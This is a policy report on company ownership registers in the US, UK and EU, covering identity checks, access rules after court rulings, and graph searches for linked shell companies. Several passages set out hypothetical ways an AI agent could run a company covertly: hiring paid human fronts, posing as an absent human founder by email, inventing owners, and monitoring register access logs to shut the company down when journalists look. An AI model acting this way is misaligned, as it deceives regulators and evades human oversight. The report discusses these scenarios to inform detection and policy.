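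New York has gone further than any other state on paper, but it now requires reports only from LLCs formed abroad. Its LLC Transparency Act took effect on January 1, 2026, and created a database of LLC owners for government and police use. Officials told GAO that they hoped to identify bad landlords, tax evaders and employers who underpay their workers. However, the legislature borrowed its definition of a reporting company from the federal Act and FinCEN's regulations, so FinCEN's exemption for US companies also removed them from New York's law. If the states' lawsuit restores the original federal definition, New York's law would probably expand to cover LLCs formed in the United States. Bills in California and Maryland failed, and a Massachusetts bill was still under study in September 2025.

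## Checking that the named person exists and controls the company

FATF's assessors found that nobody checks the names companies send to FinCEN. Other registers now verify some of what they receive, but "verify" can mean several things. Suppose a company files a form that names Ana as its owner. The registrar could check that Ana exists, that Ana herself sent or approved the form, and that she owns or controls the company.

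Ana's passport is good evidence that she exists, and comparing its photo with the face of the person presenting it shows whether that person is Ana. Neither step shows whether she controls Company 1. To check that, the registrar would have to read share records and contracts, find out who can use the bank account, or question her about the business. Most verification covers only identity, because an identity check is quick and works the same way for every company.

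| Case | Does the named person exist? | Did that person make or approve the filing? | Does that person control the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating owner | Yes | Yes | Yes, in law |
| Human front | Yes | Yes | No |
| False identity: an invented person | No | No | No |
| False identity: a real person who does not know of the filing | Yes | No | No |
| No human owner | Nobody to check | Nobody to check | Nobody to check |

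Identity checks can detect false identities, but a human front with a genuine passport will pass them. Even a check on control might not expose a front who really holds the shares, because the law may treat that person as the owner even though an AI decides how to vote.

### How the UK came to check identities

Companies House, the UK registrar, long registered any company whose forms were complete, without investigating them, as Lipson explains in *Getting Companies House in order*. The register came to include directors named Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026).

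Stolen names did more harm than joke ones. Biometric Update's *UK business registry says yes chef to hundreds of cloned IDs* reported that more than 750 fake companies joined the register within six weeks in 2024. Some imitated the restaurants of well-known chefs so that fraudsters could borrow money and place orders they would never pay for. Employees learned they were on the register only when they began to get puzzling calls. An AI agent could have filed the same forms using the names of real people.

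The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar, Companies House, powers to question what it receives. Since March 2024, it has rejected thousands of suspicious filings and moved more than 140,000 companies to a default address, according to its *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* (2026). In 2025 it gained a faster way to strike off companies registered on a false basis. In September 2026 it joined the National Fraud Database, which organizations use to share fraud records, according to Liang's *Companies House gains access to UK’s National Fraud Database* (2026).

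The largest change came on November 18, 2025, when identity verification became mandatory. If Ana wants to form a UK company now, the process works like this:

1. Ana proves her identity online through GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service, or through an authorized corporate service provider. Online, she needs her address and a document such as a biometric passport from any country or a UK photo driving license, according to the guidance page *Verify your identity for Companies House*.
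2. She receives a personal code that links her to her verified identity.
3. The company can now come into existence with Ana as a director. If she is also a person with significant control, the UK term for a beneficial owner, she must verify in that role within 14 days of incorporation.
4. Every year the company files a confirmation statement, which it cannot submit until all its directors have verified.

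None of these steps tests whether Ana runs the company, and the company still decides whom to name. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) says that verification is meant to improve the register's accuracy and make it harder for criminals to use fake or stolen identities.

### Results after the first year

Existing companies had a year to comply, and many waited. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reported that at the end of June 2026, only 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of people with significant control had told Companies House that their identity was verified. By then the registrar had sent nearly a million warning letters.

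Compliance was much higher by November 11, when 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement and another 11.4 percent were "on a route" to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). The 12 million appointments in the title represent fewer people, because one person can be a director of several companies and an owner of others.

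The checks have also improved the data. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal details and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. These numbers show that honest entries contained many mistakes, but don't measure how many invented people the checks kept out.

The best available hint comes from *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, an analysis by Shareflo, which sells company administration software. Shareflo found 52,397 active private companies that were seriously late with their confirmation statement on September 1, 2026, but had not been a year before. By September 19, 13,401 of them had filed. At another 5,321, every director had verified their identity elsewhere. The remaining 33,675, about 1 percent of the companies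 Shareflo examined, had at least one director who had apparently not verified their identity.

Shareflo suspects that many of these directors cannot prove who they are. The timing is consistent with this, because the number of companies between one and twelve months late rose by 138.5 percent in a year, while the number with much longer delays hardly changed. But a director might also fail to verify their identity because the business has collapsed or the reminder went to an old address. Shareflo accepts that its data do not show fraud at any particular company.

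An unverified name is also still a weak warning sign because so many companies have yet to comply. If 11.4 percent of the UK's roughly 5.5 million companies had not complied by November, that is more than 600,000, most of them presumably run by people who are late or confused. The sign will become more useful as the number falls, especially since Companies House plans to mark unverified entries on the public register.

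Enforcement has begun with people who were easy to find. On September 16, 2026, a London court fined three directors in the first cases of this kind brought by the Insolvency Service, the agency that investigates company misconduct. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) lists fines of £80, £166 and £307, before costs. One of the three had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague continue as a director. The colleague had signed accounts and taken part in board decisions.

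The offense is acting as a director without verifying one's identity. A human front would more likely verify promptly and then take no part in the company's decisions. This might breach a director's other duties, but identity verification would not reveal it.

Several gaps remain:

- Companies that serve as directors do not yet go through verification, and in June 2026 the government had given no timetable for including them, Spotlight on Corruption reported. A UK company's one human director must verify, but the corporate directors who can outvote that person do not have to.
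- People who only file documents for a company do not have to verify either. The government has postponed that requirement until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Learnsignal's *Companies House Identity Verification* (2026).
- A security flaw in the Companies House website let any logged-in user into other companies' accounts for about five months, until March 2026. Tax Policy Associates, the group that publicized it, said an intruder could have changed directors' details. Companies House confirmed that someone could have used the flaw to alter records, as SecurityWeek's *UK Companies House Exposed Details of Millions of Firms* reported. A verified person's entry is therefore reliable only if nobody else can edit it.

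In 2018, FATF criticized the lack of verified information on the UK register, and it will evaluate the country again in 2027. That evaluation should give a better idea of whether the new checks keep false owners out.

### What company formation firms ask for

The UK lets corporate service providers verify their own clients, so the register now depends partly on how careful these firms are. The main evidence on that comes from experiments in which Sharman and several colleagues posed as customers.

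In the first, published in 2011, Sharman tried to set up a fictitious consulting business through 54 providers. Of the 45 that gave a valid reply, 17 (38 percent) required no certified proof of identity. Banks were stricter. LoPucki reports that only two of the 17 would also supply an anonymous bank account, though five would arrange an account without certified identification.

A team then repeated the idea on a much larger scale, sending 7,462 requests to 3,773 providers in 181 countries. The researchers wrote as 21 fictitious people, as Sharman explained in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some of these customers looked harmless, while others had warning signs such as a link to corruption or terrorist financing. This let the team test whether providers were more careful when the risk was higher.

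In 48 percent of replies, the provider did not ask for proper identification, which meant a certified or notarized copy of a government photo ID. In 22 percent, it asked for no identity document at all. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary by the research network EGAP, reports these figures as shares of the replies. A passage that LoPucki quotes describes them as shares of the companies the team approached, which would be a stronger result because many firms ignore emails from strangers. EGAP's version is probably safer. The team also found that providers in poor countries often followed the standard more closely than those in rich ones.

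Later work by members of the same group hasn't replaced these numbers. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analyzed requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. They mentioned international law, possible penalties or norms of good behavior in randomly chosen emails, and found that a substantial number of firms were still willing to break the rules. Findley (2022) compared the large email experiment with a database of countries' laws from 1990 to 2015, and Nielson and Sharman (2020) described a similar global test of banks. Nobody seems to have repeated the shell company requests since registers and identity checks became common, so the 48 percent figure is at least twelve years old and may well be too high today.

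Even so, the method is close to what an AI agent would do. Many providers were ready to form a company for a customer who existed only in emails. The experiments also measured only identity checks. A provider that insisted on a certified passport would have passed, even if the passport's owner was acting for someone else.

### Remote checks and synthetic identities

A remote identity check can also accept someone who does not exist. This has already happened at banks, with the "hybrid" identities that FATF described. There seems to be no published estimate of how often company registers accept synthetic identities, and the successful ones are hard to count.

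Governments have responded by relying less on pictures of documents. A biometric passport contains a chip that a phone can read, so a generated image of a passport should not pass a check that reads the chip. In September 2026, the EU's new supervisor, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), finished draft standards on how banks and other obliged entities should identify customers. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) covers which sources count as reliable and what features an electronic ID must have before a firm can rely on it. In the UK, Companies House has said it may prioritize prosecuting people who used fraudulent identity documents.

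Better identity checks would probably lead some companies to change how they deceive the register. An AI system that could no longer invent an owner might pay a real person to be named as one, and that person would not need forged papers. Investigators would then have to find out whether the named person controls the company.

### Cross-checks by banks and other firms

Obliged entities are better placed than a registrar to check whether the named person controls the company, because they deal with the company repeatedly. A bank sees who gives instructions, who signs and where the money goes. If it finds that the register names a different owner from the one it has identified, EU law requires it to send the registrar a discrepancy report.

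Some of these mismatches are only differences in format. *Firms may see leniency on discrepancy reports* (Boffa, 2026) reported that registrars may be lenient about reports on older entries, because the EU's new format for ownership data will not apply to those entries immediately. This is sensible if it saves registrars from thousands of trivial reports, but a false owner in an old entry could also go unnoticed for longer.

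The greater weakness is that the bank and the registrar may have the same wrong name. If an AI system hires someone to pose as a company's owner, and that person shows both of them the same passport and share certificate, the bank has no discrepancy to report. The cross-check works best when the company gives the bank and the registrar different information, or when the bank notices that its supposed customer knows nothing about the account.

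On December 2, 2026, AMLA published guidelines on how obliged entities should monitor customers after taking them on. It had consulted on a draft in June (CMS, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*). The underlying regulation takes effect in July 2027 and, according to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026), replaces rules that differed among the 27 member states.

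*AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that, under the final text, a change in a customer's legal form, its ownership structure or the people authorized to act for it may trigger a review. Firms should use company registries and public databases to detect such changes. Even for a low-risk customer with no activity, a review can include rechecking the register. Where a firm has to verify something, "a customer’s statement alone should not be considered sufficient".

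These guidelines are much stricter than the US rule after February 2026. When Dana withdrew from the LLC in the earlier example, a US bank could keep opening accounts for the LLC without asking again who owned it. An EU bank with a similar customer would have a reason to review the company's ownership if it found out that Dana had left. If neither the company nor the register recorded the change, the bank would have to notice some other sign of it.

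When an owner delegates the running of a company to an AI, nothing on AMLA's list has to change, because the owner may remain the only person authorized to sign. An AI that hired a series of fronts would be easier to notice, because each new signatory could lead to another review. Under the guidelines, firms should also look for networks that may be hiding who controls a business, which partly involves searching many filings at once.

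AMLA considered telling firms which registers to consult but decided against it, so firms can use official registers, commercial databases or other reliable sources. Abbott Pugh, whose OpenCheck tool combines such data, points out that a firm can't show a change in ownership without knowing who held which interest, when they held it, and where the information came from. Those details could establish, for example, that shares passed from one person to another in March, but not who had been making the company's decisions.

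AMLA goes further in one example, where a notary notices that a company buying property has recently changed owners and asks "who ultimately controls the purchasing company". This is the right question to ask a human front, but it helps only if the front knows the answer.

### Would a human front confess?

LoPucki's expectation that fronts will confess rests on one sentence in *The Puppet Masters*, a 2011 study published by the World Bank. The sentence draws on investigators' experience but, as LoPucki quotes it, doesn't include a confession rate. Investigators also know only about the fronts they identified. If a front convinced the police that they really owned the business, investigators would remember them as an owner.

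A front for an AI may talk more readily than a front for a criminal. LoPucki notes that people who hold shares for someone else may follow instructions out of loyalty, fear or mutual benefit. A stranger hired online would have little loyalty to the employer and might not know there was anything to fear. The pay would be the main reason to stay quiet, and it might not outweigh the threat of prosecution.

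But a confession is only as useful as what the person knows. Suppose an AI agent hires Leo as the director and sole shareholder of a UK company. Leo believes he works for Martin, a founder who lives abroad and communicates by email. When police ask Leo who runs the company, he tells them about Martin and hands over the emails.

Leo's confession does part of what LoPucki wanted. It shows that the person on the register doesn't make the decisions, which a passport check could not have shown. The police can also trace the messages and Leo's wages back to the accounts that sent them. However, they would be looking for a human called Martin, who does not exist. Secretive bosses abroad are common in fraud cases, so when the police failed to find Martin, they would probably conclude that he was hiding successfully. Only technical records, such as those showing who paid for the AI system and where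 it ran from, might reveal that software wrote the emails.

LoPucki's claim therefore seems to hold for whether Leo will admit that he is a front, but not for whether his admission will expose the AI. To find out whether an AI is in control, investigators also have to treat "Martin" as an unverified name and ask Leo whether he has ever met Martin. A video call would be weaker evidence than a meeting, because criminals already use deepfakes to pass identity checks.

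It would be harder still if Leo thought he was in charge. An AI could present itself as his assistant, explain each decision and wait for his approval, which he always gives. Leo would know what the company sells and could log in to its bank account, so he would pass the tests LoPucki suggests. He would have nothing to confess and, like the trustees in the Jersey case, might truthfully say he had found every proposal reasonable. Investigators would learn more by asking when he last rejected a proposal and what happened afterward.

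Professional nominees present a different obstacle, attorney-client privilege. LoPucki reports that almost all the investigators interviewed for the World Bank study mentioned it as an impediment to getting information. A lawyer who fronts for an AI might know little about it and have a legal reason to withhold what they do know, although it is doubtful whether privilege would protect instructions from a client that turned out to be software.

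Questioning also takes time, so Companies House could not interview the people behind 5.5 million companies, and banks would resist doing so for every customer. Some proposals for AI-run companies call for in-person checks, but a brief meeting would mostly confirm that Leo exists. Nobody would find out whether he runs the business unless they had a reason to suspect that he doesn't.

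## Who may read the data: EU registers after the 2022 court ruling

A journalist or an unpaid supplier might be the first to suspect that Leo is a front. Either can look him up, because the UK register is public. If his company were in the European Union, they might first have to show a legitimate interest, which is the reason a person outside government needs in order to read an EU register. EU lawmakers and judges have changed these access rules three times since 2015.

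### From restricted access to public registers

The Fourth Anti-Money Laundering Directive, adopted in May 2015, required every member state to set up a beneficial ownership register. Authorities and obliged entities could consult it, but anyone else had to show a legitimate interest. The directive did not define "legitimate interest". Transparency International EU's *Public access to beneficial ownership registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that countries interpreted the term differently and sometimes arbitrarily.

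Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0* describes how a tax justice group in Germany asked in 2018 who owned three entities that it suspected of tax avoidance and money laundering. In one case, a two-page explanation of its reasons was not enough. In another, the register asked for a journalist's ID, although the group was not working on a media investigation. The group eventually got the names.

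The Fifth Anti-Money Laundering Directive of 2018 dropped the condition and opened the registers to everyone. Its preamble, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), gives the reasons for publicity. The press and civil society could scrutinize the entries and help investigators. Criminals would have to worry about their reputations, because anyone dealing with a company could find out who was behind it. Banks and foreign authorities would get the information faster. Lawmakers also hoped that openness would deter money laundering.

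Public registers were soon useful to people in other countries. In 2018, Transparency International's Czech chapter used Slovakia's register to discover that the Czech prime minister had been the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company.

### The judgment of November 22, 2022

The legal challenge to public access came from Luxembourg. Sovim, a company, and WM, the beneficial owner of a real estate company, had each asked the body that runs the Luxembourg register to hide their ownership information from the public. It refused, and they sued. One argument was that publishing the information would reveal an owner's wealth and address and could lead to kidnapping. The Luxembourg District Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the 2018 rule was valid.

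In joined cases C-37/20 and C-601/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the rule requiring member states to open beneficial ownership registers to the general public. According to its press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), public access seriously interferes with the rights to private life and to the protection of personal data, under Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It lets a potentially unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances, and those people can keep the data and pass it on.

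Even a serious interference can be lawful if there is a good enough reason for it and it is strictly necessary and proportionate. The Court accepted that preventing money laundering is a good enough reason, and that public access is an appropriate way to pursue it. But it found that opening the registers to everyone intruded much more on owners' privacy than the 2015 system did, with no additional benefit against money laundering that would make up for it.

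The European Commission had pointed out that a legitimate interest is hard to define, but the Court held that this did not justify opening the registers to everyone. It also found that the directive did not define precisely enough which data would become public. The directive let countries require readers to register online and exempt owners from disclosure in exceptional circumstances, but the Court found these optional safeguards insufficient.

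Much depended on what the Court compared public access with. Public access has obvious benefits over secrecy, but over a well-run system that limits access to people with a legitimate interest, it adds only what the extra readers find. The German example suggests that the 2015 system was not well run everywhere.

Transparency International EU also disputes the harm to privacy. It argues that a register shows neither an owner's net worth nor a company's assets, that owners can usually give a work address, and that there is no evidence that disclosure has led to privacy problems. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of kidnapping. But the Court objected to strangers learning about someone's finances, whatever they did with the information, so a lack of known abuse might not have changed the result.

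The Court accepted that journalists and civil society organizations have a legitimate interest if their work is connected with fighting money laundering. Many countries were stricter, and at least eight immediately suspended public access, including for journalists. Maltese authorities rejected requests from at least one media organization and one civil society group. In Cyprus, journalists paid the fee but did not learn who owned the companies they were investigating.

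Fourteen countries formally kept their registers public. Transparency International EU found that this public access was often of little use in practice, because readers had to identify themselves, pay, or download records one at a time. Those obstacles were common before the judgment, so it did not cause all of them.

### The judgment on Italian trust mandates

The Court has since approved the narrower kind of access in a judgment of May 21, 2026, on Italian trust mandates, which Kanstinger (2026) describes in *ECJ*. Under such a mandate, a trust company administers assets in its own name while the client still owns them. Someone who looked at the ordinary records would see the trust company, much as a creditor looking for Ana would see her lawyer.

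Italy classified these mandates as similar to trusts. The trust companies therefore had to report the people behind the mandates to a section of the business register that outsiders with a legitimate interest could consult. Several of the companies challenged this and lost on most points. The Court held that a mandate, though it does not transfer ownership, can hide an owner as effectively as a trust can.

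The Court also found access based on legitimate interest compatible with the Charter, because outside readers add oversight, the rules limit who can qualify, and owners who would face serious risks can apply for an exemption. Italy lost on one point, because its courts could not grant temporary protection to an owner who had been refused an exemption. Strangers might therefore read the entry before the owner won an appeal.

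This judgment concerned the older directives' rules on trusts, so it did not settle whether the EU's current rules for companies are valid. But the company rules have the same basic design, and anyone challenging them now would have to explain why the Court should treat companies differently.

### What the Sixth Directive guarantees

The EU wrote its response to the 2022 judgment into the Sixth Anti-Money Laundering Directive, adopted in May 2024. The European Union's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024) list the people whom countries must treat as having a legitimate interest:

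- journalists whose work is connected with preventing or combating money laundering, its predicate offenses (the crimes that produce the money, such as corruption) or terrorist financing
- civil society organizations and academics with the same connection
- people and companies that are likely to do business with a company and want to be sure that the deal has no link to money laundering
- banks and similar businesses outside the EU that need to check a customer, and foreign authorities working on a specific case
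- public bodies that register companies, distribute EU funds or award public contracts
- suppliers of anti-money-laundering products to authorities and obliged entities.

Anyone else can apply case by case, but must still show an interest in preventing one of the same crimes.

Registers show different information to different readers. Authorities that fight money laundering get "immediate, unfiltered, direct and free access" under the European Union's *General rules regarding access to beneficial ownership registers by competent authorities* (2024). The European Union's *Central beneficial ownership registers* (2024) requires each register to hold information on nominees and the statement a company makes when it has no beneficial owner or cannot determine one. Obliged entities can see both when they check a customer, but neither is on the list of what readers with a legitimate interest are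 entitled to see.

| Information | Authorities that fight money laundering | Journalists, civil society groups and academics who qualify | Possible business partners who qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's name, month and year of birth, country of residence, nationality, and type and size of interest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past owners and a description of the ownership structure | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
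| Statement that there is no beneficial owner, or that the company could not determine one | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Nominee arrangements | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The European Union's *Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition of a legitimate interest* (2024) explains how to apply. The register checks the applicant's identity and occupation. A possible business partner must also show a connection with the particular company, but journalists and civil society groups need not. Since November 10, 2026, the register has had to answer within 12 working days, though it can extend this twice, to a total of 36, if it receives a rush of requests. A successful applicant gets a certificate that lasts three years, and registers in other member states must accept it as proof of occupation.

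These rules should prevent the worst problems Transparency International found when it tested access in 14 countries in 2025. According to its *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*, Sweden granted access instantly, while France and Austria took about 20 days. Germany had not answered a March request by the time the results came out that autumn. Nearly all the online portals required a national or EU electronic ID, which shut out most applicants from elsewhere. None of the 14 countries provided historical data.

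Hungary took four months to refuse access, and asked for proof of close legal, business or family ties to the company. Ireland refused because Transparency International had not linked the company to a convicted person or to assets in a high-risk country. Such a condition defeats much of the purpose of giving journalists access, because they often search a register to find out whether there is anything to suspect.

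### How far the member states have got

The directive takes effect in stages. By July 10, 2025, every EU country had to have a law giving people with a legitimate interest some way to get access. The detailed rules on who qualifies, how to apply and which owners are exempt were due on July 10, 2026. Most of the directive's other rules are due on July 10, 2027, when the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation also begins to apply.

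Many countries missed the first two dates. In September 2025, the Commission sent letters to 11 of them, and MLex's *Eleven EU states pressed to fully implement money-laundering rules* (2025) names the countries. On September 25, 2026, the Commission sent letters of formal notice to 18 countries. Seven countries, including Germany and Poland, received letters both times. A letter of formal notice is the first step in the EU's procedure against a country that breaks EU law, as The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) explains.

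The 18 countries had two months to reply. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, checked what each had done by November 25.

| Position on November 25, 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| New access rules in force | Austria |
| Law passed, but access not yet available under it | Greece |
| Bill in parliament | Germany, Netherlands, Poland |
| Public consultation finished | Bulgaria |
| Change of plan announced | Estonia |
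| No new step found | Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Finland, France, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Portugal, Romania, Spain |

The list of countries that received the Commission's letters is a poor guide to where a journalist can get information. The letters concern whether a country has told the Commission that its laws are complete. France and Luxembourg received letters, although both already grant access to people with a legitimate interest. Ireland and Hungary did not, although both had refused Transparency International access the year before. Czechia, which also received a letter, closed its public register in December 2025 until it could put the new procedures in place, according to the data vendor Kyckr.

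If the Commission finds a country's reply unsatisfactory, it can issue a reasoned opinion, which is a formal demand to comply, and then take the country to the Court of Justice.

### Austria and Estonia

Austria was the only one of the 18 to move from a new law to working access within the two months. It already had a system, which Transparency International had tested in 2025. Austria asked for the applicant's employment contract and charged €4 per extract, but the data it provided were among the most complete of any country's.

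The new Austrian rules came into force on November 5, 2026, and also cover applications submitted earlier. The register must decide on an application within 12 working days. Its decisions are valid throughout the EU, and it issues certificates automatically. A journalist who covers corruption should therefore be able to get a certificate in Vienna and use it to apply in other EU countries. How well that works will depend on those countries, most of which have not yet built their part of the system.

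Estonia has kept its register open to everyone. Users can search by company or by person, and searching for a person can show that two apparently unrelated businesses have the same owner (Teige, 2026, *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership*). A reader who suspected that Leo was a paid front could check whether the register also listed him as the owner of other companies.

The government had intended to end this in the summer. The e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026* announced that only people authorized by the Ministry of Finance would be able to see owners. The register would also stop publishing the data as downloadable files, which allow much broader searches than looking up one company at a time. The plan did not take effect on schedule, but in early November *Минфин вернулся к идее засекретить бенефициаров* (2026), an article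 in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reported that ministries were again preparing amendments. Readers would have to make a separate request and get the Finance Ministry's permission. On November 19, the cabinet acknowledged that it had missed the July deadline.

For now, the country that has not complied offers more access than the one that has. Estonia could also have used national law to keep the data public, as its neighbor Latvia did, according to Деловые ведомости's *Латвия оставит данные о бенефициарах публичными, Эстония ограничит доступ* (2026). Transparency International had recommended something similar in 2023, because ownership data are useful for more than fighting money laundering. An owner could still argue in court that such a law violates the same privacy rights.

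### Could someone looking for AI-run companies get access?

Suppose Nadia, a technology reporter, hears that AI systems are running several companies that rent out apartments in Vienna. She wants to know who owns the companies, but she does not suspect anyone of a crime.

Nadia probably does not qualify automatically, because a journalist's work must be connected with fighting money laundering, its predicate offenses or terrorist financing. An academic who studies AI-run companies would have the same problem. Nadia could apply case by case, but wanting to know whether an AI runs the company is not an accepted reason. If she were about to rent one of the apartments, she could ask as a possible business partner, but only about her own landlord and only to make sure that the deal had no link to money laundering.

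Nadia's colleague Tomas, who covers financial crime, could get a certificate and would not have to show a link to each company he looked up. But he could not safely use it for Nadia's story, because a register can refuse or withdraw access if it has a reasonable concern that someone will use the information for purposes unconnected with preventing money laundering. Whether someone outside government may look up an AI-run company therefore depends mostly on their job and purpose, rather than on the company.

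Nadia would have a better chance if she could truthfully connect her work with crime. FATF has warned that AI agents could run automated money laundering and set up networks of shell companies. Investigating whether the rental companies had invented their owners or hired people to pose as owners would fit that concern, even if she did not yet suspect a particular company. The directive requires a connection with preventing money laundering but no evidence that anyone has laundered money. A strict registrar might still disagree, as Ireland's did with Transparency International.

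A researcher studying how many ordinary owners leave their decisions to an AI would find it harder to justify access, because doing so is not a crime. But the researcher would lose little if refused, since the register entry for such an owner does not mention the AI.

The restrictions matter more when a company has no human owner. Its most revealing entry would be the statement that it has no beneficial owner, which authorities and obliged entities can see but readers with a legitimate interest might not. A journalist with a certificate could still notice oddities in the description of the ownership structure, such as two companies owning each other. A possible business partner is not entitled to that description and might get an empty result that doesn't show whether the owner is missing, exempt from disclosure or late in filing.

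Privacy is a weak reason for hiding a statement that a company has no beneficial owner. The 2022 judgment protects people from strangers learning about their finances, but this statement alone does not identify anyone. Countries could probably publish it without conflicting with the judgment, as long as they left out the names of the senior managers listed with it. LoPucki expected a blank entry to arouse suspicion, but it can do so only among people who can see it.

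Authorities can see far more than Nadia, but the directive defines them by their role in fighting money laundering and related crimes. They include financial intelligence units, which analyze reports of suspicious payments, and the police and prosecutors who investigate these crimes. An agency that only supervises AI would not seem to qualify, and might have to ask another authority for help. The bodies that run the registers can also inspect a company's premises if they doubt its entry, according to *New Anti-Money Laundering Directive (AMLD 6)* (Wahl, 2024). Inspectors might find an AI-run company's office empty, but many small companies run by people have no office staff either.

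Banks can consult the registers to check their customers, but not to search for AI-run companies in general. For any one customer, though, a bank can see the statement that there is no beneficial owner, as well as payments and signatures that Nadia could not see even with a certificate.

A search can also warn the company. Registers must not alert a company when someone with a legitimate interest looks it up, but they keep a record of these readers, and a beneficial owner can ask for it under EU data protection law. The register must not identify readers who are journalists or civil society groups, but it must tell the owner their occupation. An AI that had hired Leo could have him make this request every month. If the answer was "journalist", the AI could close the company or move its business to another one. Tomas could still look up the old company's owners for five years after it closed,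 but he would have to find the new company himself.

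## Searching register data for mass-formed and linked companies

Tomas might find the new company quickly if Leo were listed as its owner too, or if it used the old company's address. To do that, he would need to search a whole register at once, but EU access rules mostly let him look up one company at a time. The UK publishes its register as bulk data that anyone can download. The United States has little data to search, because companies formed there no longer report their owners.

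### Turning filings into a graph

Researchers search a register by turning it into a graph, which in this sense is a network of points and links. Each company, person and address becomes a point, called a node, and each filing adds links, such as one from a company to its owner. Suppose a very small register holds these five filings:

| Company | Formed | Address | Owner on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
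| Acorn | March 3 | 5 Mill Street | Miranda A. Evans |
| Birch | March 3 | 5 Mill St. | Miranda Evans |
| Cedar | March 3 | 5 Mill Street | Dogwood |
| Dogwood | March 4 | 5 Mill Street | Cedar |
| Elm | March 4 | 5 Mill Street | Fir, a foreign company |

The analyst then merges records that describe the same person or place. Two spellings of one street name are easy to merge, but it is harder to tell whether two owners with the same name are the same person. The UK register gives an owner's month and year of birth, which Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, found was sometimes too little to distinguish people with a common name. Owners also often give a different correspondence address for each company. Merging records too readily makes two strangers look like one suspicious owner, while merging too cautiously makes one person with 200 companies look like 200 people.

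Software can score how similar two names are, but someone has to decide what score counts as a match. *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry* (Garcia-Bernardo, Witteman and Vlaanderen, 2021) compared the names of Dutch companies by cutting them into three-character pieces. Vistra Management Services and Vita Management Services scored 80 percent, although they are different companies. Another pair scored 92 percent and did belong to the same group, so the study required more than 90 percent. The personal codes that UK directors and owners now receive when they verify their identity should make matching easier, at least for Companies House.

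If the analyst decides that the two Mirandas are the same person, the graph has eight nodes:

```
Acorn    --owner-->  Miranda Evans
Birch    --owner-->  Miranda Evans
Cedar    --owner-->  Dogwood
Dogwood  --owner-->  Cedar
Elm      --owner-->  Fir  --owner-->  (no record)

Acorn, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm  --address-->  5 Mill Street
```

The analyst can now search it for several patterns:

- **Shared addresses:** Five companies use 5 Mill Street.
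- **Bursts of formation:** All five formed within two days.
- **Owners with implausibly many companies:** Miranda has two, which is ordinary. Two hundred would not be.
- **Loops:** Cedar and Dogwood own each other.
- **Chains that end nowhere:** Elm leads to Fir, and Fir leads to nobody.

The address connects all eight nodes. Without it, the graph splits into three groups: Miranda's two companies, the loop, and Elm with its foreign owner. If 5 Mill Street is the office of a company formation agent with thousands of clients, the three groups may be unrelated.

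*No Data Is Not No Risk* (2026) measured how misleading such links can be, using an ownership graph of 11.4 million companies and other legal entities. A misconduct database covered about 298,000 of them. Of the entities without a misconduct label, 92 percent were within three links of one with known misconduct, so an analyst who treated every connection as suspicious would suspect nearly all of them. The share within three links fell to 26 percent when the researchers ignored paths through hubs, the nodes with very many links.

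### What Global Witness found in the UK register

In 2018 Global Witness and volunteer data scientists from DataKind UK put more than 10 million UK company records into a graph database. The average company had 1.13 beneficial owners, and 87 percent had named at least one. Most of what they found was ordinary, but they also found many examples of the patterns above.

| Pattern in March 2018 | Companies | A possible innocent explanation |
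|---|---|---|
| The company declares that it has no beneficial owner | 335,010 | Nobody holds more than 25 percent |
| The address is a "company factory" with thousands of companies | More than 208,000 | A lawful agent provides the address |
| A foreign company appears as the owner but probably does not qualify | 10,150 | The company misunderstood the rules |
| The owner controls more than 100 companies | More than 9,000 | The owner sells shelf companies |
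| The company belongs to a loop | 328 | Someone made a mistake on the form |

A follow-up analysis, Global Witness' *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks*, counted 228,295 companies at company factories or mailbox addresses.

UK law prohibits companies from owning each other in a circle, so the 328 companies in loops were the easiest to justify investigating. Chains that led up to a company with no declared owner were much more common. They included 46,042 companies, not counting those that declared no owner themselves.

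Comparing addresses helped with the largest group, the companies that declared no beneficial owner. At addresses with more than 100 companies, an average of 3 percent made this declaration, but at some the figure was 99 percent. At one business center in Leeds, 95 percent of the 1,157 companies declared no owner. A man with convictions for fraud and tax evasion was director of 761 of these, many of them dormant. Hundreds of such declarations at one address are much harder to explain than a single one, which may come from a company like the restaurant that five friends own equally.

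Global Witness also scored each company by counting its warning signs, such as being owned by a disqualified director or sharing an address with a suspected money launderer. Only 2,682 companies had three or more. That is few enough for people to check by hand, but nobody knows how many of these companies had done anything wrong.

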